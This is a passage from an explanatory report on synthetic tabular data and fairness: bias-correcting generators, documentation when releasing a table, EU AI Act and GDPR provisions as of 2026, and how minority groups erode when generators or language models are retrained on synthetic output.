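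The demographic parity rule left classifiers trained on diffusion and TabPFN data no better than guessing. To find out how much of the fairness came from lost accuracy, Golob and colleagues randomly scrambled outcomes in uncorrected tables from 11 datasets until the classifiers lost as much AUROC as they had under the rules. With TabPFN, this noise narrowed the gap 98% as much as the demographic parity rule did and 82% as much as conditional fairness did. With diffusion, the figures were 96% and 75%. Most of the benefit therefore came from making the outcome harder to predict, which doesn't require a causal graph.

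Count-based generators lost less accuracy per link removed than the others. They exclude a forbidden pair of columns before fitting, so the model fits only the remaining relationships. The other generators learn all the relationships first and then have to handle combinations of values that were absent from the training data.

### Correcting the table while sampling from a diffusion model

*FairDiffuseVQVAE* uses an auto-encoder to produce a rough record and a diffusion model to refine it for a specified group. Training includes no fairness penalty. When generating the table, the method specifies each of the two groups half the time, which on its own changes only the groups' sizes.

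The experiments nevertheless showed more equal decisions, measured as the lower group's approval rate divided by the higher group's. A ratio of 1 means parity, and the steady-job rule scores 0.5. Averaged over three datasets, the ratio rose from 0.46 with real training data to 0.70. But AUROC was only 0.71, compared with 0.86 for the diffusion model TabSyn, and the average error in single columns was 0.194, compared with 0.015. The gain may therefore come more from blurred records than from the equal sampling. The paper also acknowledges that it has no theoretical guarantee of fairness.

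Results varied widely over three random starts. On a bank dataset, the average ratio was 0.69 with a standard deviation of 0.24, so a single table could be much fairer or much less fair than the average suggests. On COMPAS, the smallest dataset, 81% of synthetic rows were closer to a training record than to a held-out one, compared with the roughly 50% expected without copying.

### Reweighting, repeated records and new data

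Reweighting changes how much each real record counts and adds no synthetic ones. A standard version gives each combination of group and outcome the total weight it would have if group and outcome were unrelated. In the loan table, each B repayer gets a weight of 1.49 and each B defaulter 0.61, which makes the weighted repayment rate 65.6% in both groups. A classifier whose only input is whether the applicant has a job then estimates a 79% chance of repayment for applicants with jobs and 22% for those without, and the decisions do not change. If group is also an input, the estimate for B applicants without jobs is 38%, and they are still refused. Reweighting leaves the gap open here but does not cause the 480 defaults.

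Golob and colleagues also compared changes to the generator with fairness methods that users can apply after the table is released. All the classifiers were trained on tables generated by MST with a privacy budget of ε = 10, and the fairness gaps were measured on real people.

| Method | Adult gap | COMPAS gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.073 | 0.190 |
| Reweighting the synthetic table | 0.085 | 0.093 |
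| Adjusting final decisions to equalise odds | 0.015 | 0.023 |
| Conditional fairness in the generator | 0.029 | 0.155 |
| Demographic parity in the generator | 0.006 | 0.148 |

Adjusting the final decisions was the most consistent method, but it requires each applicant's group, which a lender may not be allowed to use. Every method was at most about one percentage point more accurate than always giving the most common answer, and some were less accurate, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method preserves useful predictions.

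The main argument for correcting the data during generation is that every later user receives the corrected data. This is a good argument when the publisher knows what decisions the data will be used for and does not trust users to correct for bias themselves. It is weaker for a general-purpose table, because users who need the original relationships cannot recover them.

Simple resampling remains competitive. In the benchmark used by *FairDiffuseVQVAE*, the resampling method FairCB raised the average ratio of approval rates to 0.56 while keeping AUROC at 0.86. Nearly all of that gain came from the bank dataset, so FairCB is not dependable, but it reduced accuracy much less than the diffusion method did.

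Only new real records can show that a small group differs from the majority in ways the existing records miss. For the group with 25 job holders, finding another 75 would cut the standard error of their repayment rate from 8 points to 4. Synthetic records, however many, can't reduce that error unless the generator uses data from people who are truly similar. Marchesi and colleagues warn that synthetic data should not discourage efforts to include underrepresented groups. New records must also come from a sound process, because more of the same biased measurements would make a wrong estimate look more certain.

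A lender who wants to help group B should therefore begin by weighting or repeating B's existing records, and use a conditional generator only if it does better than these methods for real members of B over several runs. If B has too few real members to test this, the lender can't justify relying on the generator, and the money is better spent on collecting data.

### When changing the data is defensible

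The edit to the loan table could be right or harmful. Suppose the lender recorded many late payments by B applicants as defaults, and a follow-up found that 60% of those without steady jobs eventually repaid in full. Raising their repayment rate in the table from 20% to 60% would then correct an error, and the lender's own rule would support lending to them. If the follow-up instead confirmed the 20%, the same edit would result in 480 people receiving loans they could not repay. The table is identical in both cases, so only outside evidence can justify the edit.

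That evidence should also determine how large the change is. A penalty such as TabFairGAN's reduces the gap in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. If better records showed that the true repayment rate was 35%, a generator that raised the recorded rate to 60% would still produce inaccurate data.

Changing accurate figures is harder to defend, because it can remove evidence of an injustice, such as employers turning B applicants away. Ordinary quality checks might miss the change. In Golob and colleagues' experiments, the causal cuts changed the average distance between real and synthetic column pairs by only 0.001 to 0.003. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* lists hiding bias in this way among the possible misuses of its method.

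A table with altered figures can still be acceptable training data for one stated decision, if the publisher explains the change, keeps the original figures available and tests the decisions on real people. It should not be used as evidence about how the groups live or how a lender treats them. A lender who wants to give more loans to B despite the current repayment rates can often do so more openly by changing the lending rule. The loan records then still show the original disadvantage, who received the extra loans and how many repaid.

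## Releasing synthetic data and training on it again

Publishers should release a synthetic table with a note saying which groups the generator reproduced badly and which figures they changed on purpose, because users cannot see this from the table alone. They should also mark the records as synthetic, because someone may later train another generator on them, and errors in small groups can grow each time this happens.

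### What to publish with the table

In *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS*, Jiang, Domingues and Mendes (2025) review the rules for the European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for sharing health data. They warn that synthetic data can mislead users if the publisher does not disclose its methods, their limits and how it validated the results. The table below shows what a full record of this information could contain for the loan table in which group B lost the link between job and repayment.

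| Item | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Where the records came from, the number of real people in each group, known biases | 10,000 past applicants, 1,000 of them from group B |
| Generator | Type, version, settings, number of runs, privacy budget | CTGAN, default settings, best of five runs, no privacy guarantee |
| Deliberate changes | Added records, removed categories, fairness corrections | None |
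| Checks | Every group and intersection tested, with the measure used | Job and repayment within A and within B |
| Failures | Groups that failed, and groups too small to test | Job and repayment are unrelated in B |
| Tested uses | The task, the type of classifier and the results for real people in each group | A decision tree refuses everyone in B |
| Label | A mark in every row | Synthetic, loan table 1, first generation |

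The number of real people in a group limits what the synthetic records can show about it, and users cannot work out that number from the table. The list of failures needs to name the groups, because a general warning that rare combinations may be inaccurate gives users no way to decide which results to trust. Groups too small to test also need their own entry, since users would otherwise assume that they had passed.

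Some of this information can expose people. An exact count for a group of five may help an attacker identify its members, so the publisher should round it or give a range. If the table has a differential privacy guarantee, test results calculated from the real records must count toward its privacy budget, and the publisher should keep the random seed secret because anyone who knew it might be able to reproduce the noise and subtract it.

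A label in the file name that marks data as synthetic is lost when someone merges the table with another, so it is safer to label every row. The label can also give the row's generation, meaning the number of generators between it and data from real people. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) suggest in *Fairness Feedback Loops* that data curators adopt archivists' standards for describing where records come from.

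### EU law in late 2026

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their data for biases and correct them. A provider usually needs to know people's ethnicity to find an ethnic bias, but EU law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, health and religion. Article 10 therefore included an exception that allowed providers to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this was strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be sufficient.

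The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and put this exception in a new Article 4a. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. They may use sensitive data only when strictly necessary to detect biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also limit re-use, secure the data and delete them after correcting the bias, but the article does not require anyone to look for bias.

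The condition about synthetic data still applies. The law firm DLA Piper describes it as one of several safeguards, all of which providers of high-risk systems must meet. In practice, somebody has to compare the synthetic data with real sensitive data to find out whether the synthetic data are good enough. If the publisher of a synthetic table has made that comparison and lists the groups for which the synthetic data failed, a lender can use the list to argue that it needs real data about those groups. Without such a list, a lender might test its classifier on synthetic applicants, find no bias and wrongly conclude that it has no reason to use real data.

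EU data protection authorities supported the aim of the amendment but were concerned about wider use of sensitive data, according to Mondaq, a legal news site. They were commenting on the European Commission's proposal, which required only that the use be "necessary". Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, raised the standard to "strictly necessary".

Most duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those that decide access to essential services, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

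Publishers must also comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Fitting a generator to real people's records counts as using personal data, even if the publisher never releases those records. The output is exempt only if it is anonymous. Jiang and colleagues explain that this means nobody could reasonably re-identify a person, given the time, cost and technology required. Their review lists three risks, which it attributes to the French regulator CNIL and a working party of EU regulators. An attacker might single out one person, link records about the same person across datasets, or infer something sensitive about someone. These risks are higher for small groups, so a publisher who wants to call a table anonymous should test those groups separately.

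ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes proposed changes to the GDPR that would let developers rely on "legitimate interests" to train AI on personal data, and would create an exception for sensitive data that end up in training sets. Article 4a covers a different case, the deliberate use of sensitive data to look for bias. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the proposals were not yet law in October 2026, when EU member states agreed on their negotiating position.

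Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output as artificial. The law firm Cobalt says the rule has applied since 2 August 2026, though providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply. According to Cuatrecasas, the rule covers systems that generate audio, images, video and text. It does not mention tables, so publishers should not rely on it to ensure that synthetic records of applicants or patients are labelled.

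### How chance removes a group

Suppose someone fits a generator to 1,000 records, five of them from one group, and draws 1,000 synthetic records. Another person fits a generator to those records and draws 1,000 more, and so on. Assume that every generator is perfect, so that each new record belongs to the group with a probability equal to the group's share of the previous table. The chance that the first synthetic table contains nobody from the group is

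0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.0067

or about 0.7%. If the group survives, its size has probably changed. Should it fall to three, the next generator would treat 0.3% as the true share, and the chance of losing the group in the next round would rise to about 5%. Once the group reaches zero it cannot return, because no later generator learns that it exists.

| Members among the first 1,000 records | Chance of loss within 1 round | Within 5 rounds | Within 10 rounds | Within 20 rounds | Eventually |
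|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% | 63% | 99.5% |
| 20 | almost 0 | 0.2% | 3% | 16% | 98% |
| 50 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1% | 95% |

A group's share is as likely to rise as to fall, so its average over many repetitions of the whole process stays at the starting value, p. But within each repetition, the share keeps changing at random until one group holds every record, so each group ends with a share of either 1 or 0. For the average to remain p, a group must end up with every record with probability p and disappear with probability 1 − p, which explains the last column.

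The publisher can easily prevent this kind of loss by drawing more records or by requesting a fixed number from each group. Drawing 100,000 records is almost as easy as drawing 1,000, and a group with 500 members would almost never disappear within 20 rounds. But neither step corrects the mistakes that real generators make. If each generator reproduces a group at only 90% of its previous share, a group that starts at 1% of the table falls to 0.35% after ten rounds, however many records the publisher draws.

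A group can also lose variety even if its number of records stays fixed. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, prove this for a simple generator that fits a normal distribution to its data. When each generation learns only from the last one's output, the average drifts randomly and the variance eventually shrinks to zero. The variance shrinks faster when samples are small. If a group has five records in every generation, the variance of a column such as income typically halves about every 2.6 generations. With 50 records, halving takes about 34 generations, and with 1,000 about 690.

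### GANs that learn from their own output

Alemohammad and colleagues tested the same process on StyleGAN2, a GAN for images. They trained the first model on 70,000 photographs of faces and each later one only on faces generated by earlier models. Within five generations, the faces became less realistic and less varied, and cross-hatched marks that were faint at first spread across them.

They then repeated the test with truncation at ψ = 0.7, which pulls codes towards the average. The faces stayed realistic but lost variety even faster. A diffusion model trained on handwritten digits behaved similarly. Its digits were illegible by the tenth generation unless a comparable setting was used. That setting kept them legible, but the model produced little more than one version of each digit.

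No results were reported for demographic groups in these experiments, but truncation is particularly dangerous for minority groups. In the earlier example of truncated faces, a group making up 4% of the images had codes above 1.75. Truncation at 0.7 would reduce its share to about 0.6%. If a new generator were trained on those images and its user truncated again, the share would fall to about 0.02%. The images would still be sharp, so a person looking at them might not notice the loss.

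### Successive generators and classifiers

Wyllie and colleagues studied what happens when classifiers, as well as generators, learn from their predecessors. They trained a VAE on real images, along with one classifier to identify each image's class and another to identify its group. The first classifier in the series learned from the VAE's images, using labels from the real-data class classifier. Each later VAE learned from the previous VAE's images, and each later classifier learned from the new VAE's images, labeled by the previous classifier. The researchers also used the two classifiers trained on real images to estimate how many images of each group and class the VAEs produced.

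One of their datasets was CelebA, which contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The classifiers predicted whether someone had labelled each person attractive, a subjective label with many known errors. Wyllie and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by 15% and the minority group disappeared completely from the generated images within ten generations.

The minority group was men, who made up 42% of the photographs. Chance would almost never remove a group that large so quickly, even with only 1,000 images per generation, so the VAEs must have consistently produced too many faces that the classifier labelled female. The result shows that repeated training can remove even a large group, but it is little help in estimating how much faster a small one would disappear. The fall in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the classifiers did little better than guessing from the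 start, whereas one trained on the real photographs was 82% accurate.

With coloured handwritten digits, the images became useless after about 15 generations, but the two colour groups remained fairly balanced. With coloured house numbers, the images became useless after only five generations, and one combination of colour and class came to dominate. Wyllie and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict which group will dominate, so a publisher cannot assume that the largest will.

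Their results also show that the decline is easy to miss. When they compared each classifier's answers with its predecessor's, the classifier seemed almost 100% accurate and had almost no equalised odds gap. Each classifier had learned the previous one's mistakes, and only the original data revealed them. Anyone who trains a series of generators should therefore keep a set of real test records from the beginning.

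### Corrective sampling

Wyllie and colleagues tried to slow the loss by choosing a more balanced set of images for each training step. Their method, STAR, draws more images than it needs, estimates the group and class of each, and fills an equal quota for each combination as far as the drawn images allow. It fills any remaining places at random.

Suppose a training step needs 100 images and the method may draw 25 extra. With two groups and two classes, each of the four combinations has a quota of 25. If one combination makes up 4% of the generator's output, the 125 images contain about five examples of it. The method uses all five, which raises the combination's share only to about 5%, and fills the other 20 places in its quota mostly with common combinations.

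In all four datasets, applying STAR to the generators preserved the balance of groups and classes better than applying it to the classifiers. On CelebA, the generated images included more men with STAR than without it, but the groups were still unequal. STAR worked worst for the smallest intersections in FairFace, a collection of faces with roughly equal numbers from seven racial groups. The first generator had produced too few faces from most of these groups, which left few to select. The classifier that assigned race was also only 62% accurate, so many faces counted towards the wrong quota.

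Repeated selection is also risky, because the few available minority images go through more rounds of generation and labelling than the majority images. With tabular data, the publisher can avoid part of this problem by selecting real members of the minority group instead of synthetic ones.

### Keeping real data in the mix

The main reply to these findings is that few people would train only on synthetic data. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) cites two studies from 2024 which found that keeping enough human data can prevent or reduce the decline. Wyllie and colleagues also found that the decline slowed greatly when half of the training data was real.

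Alemohammad and colleagues are less optimistic about reusing the same real data. They trained each new StyleGAN2 on all the original photographs plus images from every earlier generation. Quality and variety still fell, though more slowly. They conclude that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline. But their test covered only a few generations, so the losses might have levelled off later.

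Adding fresh real data worked better. With enough new real records in every generation, quality and variety stopped falling, and the final result did not depend on how good the first generator was. A modest amount of synthetic data helped, because it passed on information from the real records that earlier generators were trained on. Too much made the results worse, and the safe amount was smaller when the generator was biased towards typical records.

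The reply is weaker for small groups, because real data that is enough on average may include almost none of their members. In one of Alemohammad and colleagues' simulations, each generation received 100 new real records and 900 synthetic ones. A group that makes up 0.5% of the population would be missing from the 100 real records about 61% of the time. The group could reappear in a later generation, but a generator would have little chance to learn how its members differ from one another.

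Real data also cannot help a group that the generator does not learn. Suppose half of every training set is real and a group makes up 1% of the real records. If each generator reproduces the group at 90% of its share of the training data, the group's share of the output settles at about 0.82% instead of falling towards zero. If each generator drops the group completely, the group's share of the output is always zero. The group then makes up only 0.5% of the training data, so it is even harder to learn than at the start.

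The real data may change too, because people who keep getting bad decisions may stop using a service. If group B's applicants learn that the lender refuses everyone like them, they will stop applying, and the group will look even smaller in the next set of real records. Wyllie and colleagues simulated this on the coloured digits by choosing the real half of the data according to the previous classifier's decisions. Real data still slowed the decline, but it mainly protected the majority unless the classifiers used corrective sampling. The two colour groups were equally large in the original data, so the experiment did not test a group that started out small.

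A publisher that wants to update a synthetic table should therefore fit each new generator to the original real records, and to new real records where possible, instead of to the previous synthetic table. If it can keep only some of the real records, it should prioritize those from small groups.

### Language models became less fair first

Evidence from language models suggests that tests of general quality can miss the early effects on groups. Proskurina and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 real short biographies from 28 professions. They then had it write a new version of each biography from the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words), trained it on the new versions and repeated the process.

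They then tested how well the model recognised the professions of real men and women. For each of the 28 professions, they calculated the difference between men and women in the share of biographies classified correctly, then combined these differences into one gap. They also tested the model's general knowledge with MMLU. A separate model continued to train on the real biographies.

| Further rounds of training | Gender gap, real text (points) | Gender gap, synthetic text (points) | MMLU, real text | MMLU, synthetic text |
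|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| 1 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 40.3% | 42.0% |
| 4 | 12.6 | 20.4 | 34.6% | 33.8% |

After one round of training on synthetic text, the gender gap had widened, while the MMLU score had hardly changed. The gap changed much more for some professions than it did on average. Before the synthetic rounds, the model's recognition rate was 9 percentage points higher for female nurses than for male nurses. After five rounds, it was 43 points higher.

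Proskurina and colleagues describe this as a loss of fairness that comes before the general decline, but the comparison with real text suggests that the two had different causes. The MMLU score fell almost as much when the model trained repeatedly on real biographies, so most of that decline probably came from the narrow training material. The gender gap widened only with synthetic text. General performance was therefore a poor measure of the damage from synthetic text, regardless of whether fairness declined first.

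The gap did not always keep growing. When the model wrote biographies from three examples instead of from the opening words, the gap rose from 13.2 to 18.8 points after two rounds, then fell back to 13.5 after five. By then the model's accuracy at recognising professions had dropped from 80% to 72%, so the narrower gap was not clearly an improvement. The study covers one small model and one kind of bias, and larger models may behave differently. Its method is still useful for tabular data, because anyone who trains a new generator on synthetic records can test each generation on the same real people, group by group, and compare it with a generator retrained on the original data.
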